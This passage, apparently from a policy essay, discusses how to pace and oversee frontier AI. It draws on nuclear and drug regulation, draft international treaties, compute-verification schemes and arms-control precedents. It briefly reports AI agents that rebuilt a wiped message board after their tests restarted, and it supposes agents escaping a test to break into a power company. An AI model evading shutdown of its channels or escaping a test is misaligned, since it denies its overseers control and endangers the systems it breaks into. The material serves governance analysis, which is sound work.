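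Delay of this kind can cost lives. Our World in Data estimates that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly from air pollution. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing that much coal power would prevent about 200 deaths a year. The number is probably lower for modern American coal plants with good filters. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released in an accident at a commercial American reactor. Either the regulation works very well or there is more of it than necessary, and the safety record alone isn't enough to tell which.

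The commission is not the only reason the United States built so few reactors for decades. Utilities cancelled dozens in the 1970s and 1980s because demand for electricity grew less than they had expected and interest rates rose. At Vogtle, the licence took about four years and construction another eleven, while the cost more than doubled to over $30 billion. Critics are right that changing safety requirements also slow construction, but the builders made many mistakes of their own.

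For AI, the warning is that a regulator need not refuse anything to stop an industry. It can ask questions at $300 an hour.

### Thalidomide and the drugs that came late

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had been there a month. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, while the company complained to her superiors. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. There were about 17 known cases in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples.

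One stubborn official prevented thousands of injuries by using her power to withhold permission, even though the burden of proof was partly on her. In 1962 Congress shifted that burden to drug companies, which have since had to wait for approval and show that their drugs work.

The harm done by the new rule is harder to see. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Others replied that the decline had started before 1962 and had also happened in other countries. Critics often cite timolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved for heart attack survivors in 1981, when it estimated that such treatment could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. They multiply that figure by the number of years Europeans already had similar drugs. But the most convincing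 trial only appeared in 1981, so a good part of the delay was the time it took to find out whether the treatment worked.

Both regulators deal with dangers that are mostly local. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it. If Christiano is even roughly right about AI, one wrong approval could be irreversible, so the regulator should accept many more unnecessary delays to avoid it. If he is badly wrong, an AI regulator as slow as the nuclear one would mostly do harm, and we can't tell from history which is the case.

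### Why a regulator learns to refuse

Patients who die from an approved drug can be identified and their families can sue, while those who die because a drug is still under review usually don't know that it exists. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated his agency for failing to approve a drug.

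Suppose a new AI model would bring benefits worth 10 units and has a 2% chance of causing damage worth 100. The expected damage is 2, so on average the model is worth releasing. But if the official gets all the blame for damage and no credit for benefits, she expects a loss of 2 from approving and none from refusing, so she refuses. She would approve only if she were also blamed for at least a fifth of the benefits she withheld.

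If the possible damage rises to 1,000, the expected damage is 20, the model is not worth releasing, and the official's bias leads her to the right answer. I think people who want slower development would still be short-sighted to welcome the bias, because an agency that refuses harmless models along with dangerous ones will make enemies of everyone who wanted the harmless ones, and a president can replace its leaders.

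### Deadlines and balanced mandates

In 1992 Congress changed the FDA's incentives by letting it charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications within a fixed time, which later became ten months for a standard review and six for an urgent one. Review times fell by roughly half over the following decade. But in 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data, but the finding is still plausible because people often rush to meet deadlines.

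The most important part of a review deadline is what happens when it passes. If approval is then automatic, as it was in 1960, a company gains by sending reviewers more paperwork than they can read in time, while automatic refusal gives the agency a reason to wait. An AI law could instead let the agency extend the review once, by 30 days for example, if it publishes its reasons for needing longer. After that, a court could order a decision.

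Legislators can also tell a regulator to consider the harm caused by delay. In 2024 Congress ordered the nuclear commission to update its mission so that it does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, and in 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The commission then completed its safety review of a reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. This is encouraging evidence about speed, but it will take years to learn whether the faster reviews are as good.

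Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI regulator with a mandate of this kind. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount or delaying any capability beyond a set date. A company must take the computing power for extra safety research from either its customers or capability research. Taking it from customers early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, depending on the chance assumed at full speed. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

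If this held in reality, a regulator could do a lot of good without slowing capabilities, and the AI Futures plan to give customers more computing power would take it from the wrong place. But the model assumes that more computing power reliably produces more safety. Larsen and Dean want extra time because they doubt that the present approach will be enough, and changing the model's settings would not tell us whether they are right.

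### The case against a cautious veto

Even a well-designed regulator would have to answer four objections.

**Lost benefits.** Suppose a new model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a month. A three-month review would then lead to 3,000 deaths that the model could have helped prevent. The review would be justified only if it reduced the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by at least 0.3 percentage points. Reviewing the first model that can design a virus might well reduce the risk that much, but reviewing most upgrades surely would not. The regulator could limit the loss by reviewing few models and leaving the previous one on sale, so that patients miss only the improvement. A rule against using new models for AI research would affect patients even less, since it does not restrict medical use.

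Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's delay could erase the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power. Suppose the United States has 9 units to China's 1 and limits capability research to 15% of them, or 1.35 units. In an example from Larsen and Dean, an American company uses 64% of its computing power for such research. If China did the same, it would use 0.64 units, less than half the American total. But if five American companies split the 1.35 units equally, each would have 0.27, less than half of what a single national project in China could use. Parrack takes this objection seriously, along with the possibility that export controls on chips fail.

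Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, because they learn from American models and sometimes steal from them. This helps only while the Chinese companies are behind. I think the reply to the China objection is good enough for a delay of some months, but I doubt it is for a delay of several years.

A licensing requirement could protect incumbents from competition. Google could afford a licence that costs $500 million to obtain, but a start-up could not, so people are naturally suspicious when the leading company asks for one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a $30 trillion market when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Amodei's answer is that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but this means start-ups would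 lose their exemption just as they began to threaten the incumbents.

Advocates of caution should worry about capture for a different reason, because an unreliable approval would reassure the public more than no approval at all. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Licensed testers who depend on AI companies for business could make AI approvals just as unreliable.

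**Concentrated state power.** Whoever can refuse a licence can also ask for something in exchange for it. When Trump signed his order in June, Anthropic was in a legal fight with his administration over a Pentagon contract. Londono told O'Brien that the discretion given to the director of the National Security Agency was a "dangerous precedent", because the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was clashing with. Londono was talking about a voluntary scheme. If companies needed a licence, an administration could use a safety review as a pretext to delay a company's best model until the company dropped its objections to some military use.

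Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would help, and so would rules that depend on dates and measured shares of computing power more than on anyone's judgement. But judges usually defer to the government when it invokes national security, and the Slaughter case makes it harder to give the decision to someone the president cannot dismiss. Supporters have a weaker reply to this objection than to the other three, and the objection becomes more serious as AI becomes more powerful.

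## An international agreement and a body to enforce it

A US regulator could halt a training run in San Francisco but not one in Hangzhou. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a company somewhere else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Some advocates therefore argue that only a treaty covering every country with enough chips can remove each competitor's reason to race.

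No such treaty exists, but two groups have published detailed designs. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project would let development continue at a speed that the United States and China set together.

### The MIRI draft: a veto for each superpower

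The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10²³, because people have already downloaded many large models and a treaty cannot recall those copies. These limits are severe. California's law only starts to apply at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training.

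An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and both must consent to every decision. A technical body does the daily work under a director-general, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency the director-general can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The inspectors have more direct power than anyone else in the draft. A run that needs permission cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, have approved it in writing, and either can refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues say most AI oversight lacks this kind of stop authority, held by identifiable people.

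The draft is weaker on secret sites. If the council calls for an inspection of a suspicious building, the host country must open it within 24 hours, and each country can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so China could veto an inspection in China. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea, handles this better because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes against it.

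Penalties have the same problem. The council can order extra monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions, but either superpower can block a ruling against itself. The last resort therefore needs no vote. Any member with credible evidence of a serious breach may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on data centres, and the council reviews them afterwards. This threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe between two nuclear powers, much as nobody believed that the Swiss regulator would close Credit Suisse.

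A country that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack its data centres if it then pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that exit terms are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

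### Plan A: a deal without a voting rule

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about what its authors think governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The deal starts with a worldwide pause on new training runs while countries declare their computing power and negotiate. Training then resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency. Companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, though they keep the weights secret (*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, both countries later raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most gifted humans, while AI systems at that level help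 with alignment research.

Chips go into licensed data centres that both sides' auditors can enter, and auditors at the chip factories check that new chips go there too. Each government regulates its own companies. A training practice ends up banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe, though there is no council with a voting rule.

The plan describes a hypothetical dispute in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators are satisfied, but American regulators want a ban because nobody could test in advance what such a model would later learn. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

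A critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and that neither government would expose its economy to its rival without knowing how they would resolve a disagreement. One of the plan's authors replied that they would gladly adopt a better mechanism and that the loose version still improves on having no deal. Even if it does, that doesn't explain why the two governments would sign. A more modest fix would be to agree in advance on what happens during a dispute. For example, the disputed practice could stop for 90 days while a panel chosen by both sides examines it. Each side would then have a temporary veto, and neither would have to let the other decide permanently.

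The penalty for breaking the deal also applies to leaving it. Under the proposal, China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips so that the United States can't take them. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. The proposal's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

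Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres could tempt each side to strike first or to destroy them during a false alarm, and that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests. The objection is strong. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because submarines would survive a first strike, but a data centre in Mongolia would not. The critic of the voting rule adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

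The two designs differ mainly over how long a treaty can last. MIRI's halt could continue for decades. The AI Futures Project expects a complete stop to collapse within a decade or so and wants to build safer AI before then. It accepts that a complete stop would be better if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little to help safety research.

### How inspectors would check

Both designs rely on computing power because outsiders can measure it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes this point and adds that only a few companies have enough computing power for frontier development. Inspectors would work in three steps.

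1. They count the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that such production needs. Inspectors at the factories can record every new chip, and sales records help to trace old ones. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as the unit of measurement. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
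2. They monitor the data centres. Satellites and electricity records make a site with 100,000 H100s hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect trouble below 100. At declared sites, inspectors use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They can also require slow cables between chips, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for training one with current methods.
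3. They check each training run. The developer hands over its code, its data and an estimate of the total operations before it starts, and inspectors confirm that it uses only approved methods. Devices on the network cables then record what passes through. Afterwards, inspectors pick random pieces of the record, repeat the calculations in an isolated facility and compare the results, as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes.

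Random checks can be effective. If a developer falsified 1% of its training records and inspectors repeated 300 randomly chosen pieces of the training, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified piece. If the developer falsified only one piece in 10,000, they would have about a 3% chance of catching it, but the developer could not hide much training.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the total number of operations reveals little about whether a developer is obeying more specific rules. For example, a training run of permitted size might use a banned method.

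Scher and colleagues expect reliable monitoring built into the chips to take two to five years to develop, so people would have to be on site at first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) suggests that research now could make later checks cheaper and less of a threat to security, but predicts severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in weapons. The MIRI draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive military sites. That would make it easier for governments to sign, but those sites are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

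### From operations to chips and days

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second. If a training run achieves half of that, or about 990 trillion, sixteen chips perform about 1.37 × 10²¹ operations in a day (86,400 seconds). They would reach 10²² operations in about 7.3 days.

| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²²** (permission needed) | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | Under 2 minutes |
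| **10²³** (ban on further training of old models) | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| **10²⁴** (ban on new models) | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| **10²⁶** (California's threshold) | 200 years | 3.2 years | 12 days |

This is why the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. The owner of a 16-chip cluster could exceed the permission threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level, which someone with 100,000 chips could reach in a few hours.

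### Better algorithms and hidden chips

These numbers hold only until algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes two years to train on 16 chips today would take 244 days with next year's methods, 81 days a year later and nine days after four years. To keep the original two-year delay, the council would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to five after one year and to one after two. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be wrong even if it were possible.

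The trend may also have sped up since then. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Progress can come in jumps too. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. A tighter limit lasts beyond 30 days only if both superpowers approve it, so either could let the treaty weaken by withholding consent.

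The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. This may be feasible because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top companies, and perhaps a few hundred are critical. But an idea is much harder to detect than a data centre, and a few people with ordinary computers might discover a new approach without anybody noticing.

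The draft is also already dated. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to do much AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that more capable models would require restricting how people use finished models, which is more intrusive. Anthropic has since said that AI is dramatically speeding up its research, so a treaty signed now would probably need those restrictions from the start.

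A country could also hide chips. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had the equivalent of two million H100s and hid the other 1.5%, it would have 30,000, enough to complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours or one of 10²⁶ in 39 days. Those chips would draw around 40 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal in one building but easier if they were spread across thirty.

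However, the AI Futures Project calculates that even if a secret project with the hidden 1.5% broke the limit, it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. This estimate is less reassuring if secret projects benefit a lot from other people's discoveries. Under Plan A, companies publish their algorithms, and the plan acknowledges that a breakthrough like the one in its 2031 dispute would be "a huge gift" to any secret project.

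### Missile factories and nuclear reactors

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, while inspectors from each country watched the other's work. The treaty also let American inspectors live outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors live outside one in Utah, for up to 13 years.

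The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the factory and x-ray some of their cargo, but they could not go inside. Both sides accepted these checks partly because they faced the same intrusion and kept most of their secrets. American negotiators had first proposed inspections anywhere at short notice. They retreated when the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree, partly because American agencies and weapons companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. An AI company might similarly prefer monitoring devices on the cables leaving its data centre to a foreign engineer reading its code.

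The inspections ended in 2001, although the treaty had no end date. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and inspectors no longer had the right to check. The United States left the treaty in 2019. China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned kind, which gave the United States another reason to leave. An AI treaty between only two countries could fail in the same way.

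The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in far more countries and monitors over 700 facilities using some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Countries accept this partly because it gives them access to civilian nuclear technology, and the agency must protect their commercial secrets. The MIRI draft offers a similar bargain, since only members could buy AI chips or own large clusters.

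The agency has failed in two ways. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors but mostly saw only what Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at the same site. In 1997 the IAEA introduced stronger rules for finding undeclared material, but each country can choose whether to accept them. In North Korea, inspectors did detect a problem and demanded a special inspection in 1993. North Korea refused, later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency could report North Korea to the UN Security Council but had no power to stop it.

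The five recognised nuclear powers are also exempt from most of the IAEA's checks. An AI treaty would need its strictest inspections in the two strongest countries, so the missile treaty is the closer precedent. But AI would be harder to inspect because a data centre, unlike a missile factory, can change what it produces in an afternoon.

### A hotline and a scientific panel

Governments have made much less progress on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Officials had discussed sharing risk information and early warnings before the summit, according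 to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the US Treasury secretary's announcement that the talks had begun.

A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, the US government could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the published agreement does not limit training, provide for inspections or give either country the right to make the other stop anything. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps towards cooperation were important.

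A hotline might still lead to a broader agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage route to their proposed treaty, with secure communication channels in the second stage, followed by advance notice of large training runs.

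The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by contrast, assesses evidence and informs policy without prescribing it. Its first brief, on 21 September, examined the Hugging Face attack. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of the investigation, OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using, and the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. The panel also warned that today's safeguards might fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them.

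The panel can publish such warnings but cannot order OpenAI to stop a test or require a government to respond. The EU's scientific panel has more influence here because the AI Office has to respond to its alerts. The UN panel's assessments could still give a future treaty body a factual basis that neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

### Is agreement with China unlikely, or has hardly anyone tried?

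Amodei calls the more ambitious forms of global agreement "unlikely", and Rosenbacke and colleagues answer by citing the missile inspections of 1987. One precedent doesn't prove much, but it does show that bitter rivals can let each other's inspectors in.

A better reason for doubt is that China may not want the deal. Plan A assumes that China would accept an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Its critic puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in areas including batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. If China is confident, it may see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history. One of the plan's authors concedes that this would weaken China's case for signing, but replies that whoever is behind has more reason to want a deal.

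If that is right, the leader, currently the United States, may be harder to persuade. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of America's lead as a drawback of their treaty. A president would have to give up an advantage voters can understand to protect against a danger many of them doubt. Pessimists therefore have good reason to doubt that an agreement will be reached, but Chinese hostility may not be the main obstacle.

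There is also little evidence of how China would respond if asked to limit training. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they agreed on the incident channel. Nothing they announced in September suggests that either side offered to limit training if the other did the same. But the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation, so we can infer little from the lack of a breakthrough at one summit.

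Both sides of this argument can be right, since an agreement that hardly anyone has tried to negotiate is unlikely to arrive soon. The nine years would be too long for anyone who expects a catastrophe within one. Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest that domestic pacing could come first and expand into an international agreement as early as possible.

Both governments would learn more from a small trial than from another argument about China's intentions. Each country could let the other's inspectors monitor one commercial data centre for three months, with devices on the outgoing cables and no access to the code. A refusal from Beijing would give the pessimists better evidence than they have now. If Beijing accepted, both countries would learn which checks work before relying on them for their security.

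### The danger of a body that can stop AI everywhere

A body that could halt dangerous AI in any country would be unusually powerful. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments could amend the treaty for every other member. Brazil, for example, would have to register its chips and ban certain research, but it would have no vote on either rule, though it could attend a review conference every three years. The American and Chinese vetoes would prevent either government from using the council on its own, but they wouldn't protect anyone else if the two agreed.

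The right to take Protective Actions is even easier to abuse. A government could bomb a rival's data centre and present its evidence afterwards. The draft forbids using such an attack to seize territory or change a regime, and requires the attacker to state its purpose publicly. But the council reviews attacks by consensus, so a superpower could veto any finding that its own attack was unjustified.

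Plan A's critic worries more about surveillance. Inspectors would have physical access to most of the data passing through AI systems, which by then might include business plans, political strategy and private conversations. The plan reserves some computing power for services that keep no record of what users write. At the plan's largest scale, though, 100,000 H100-equivalents would have a full guarantee of this kind, and a million times as many, 100 billion, would have none.

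The plan's author answers that the plan could still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled advanced AI without public scrutiny. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the present course might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This reply is serious if superintelligence is close. If it is far away or impossible, the world would have built a surveillance system to prevent something that was not going to happen soon, or at all.

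A treaty could reduce the danger of abuse by dividing the work. One body would count chips and publish what it found, while another would order a halt, and a court with judges from many countries could lift the order within weeks. The authority to halt training could also expire every five years unless two-thirds of all members renewed it. But these limits would also give a country that wanted to race more chances to delay or escape a justified order.
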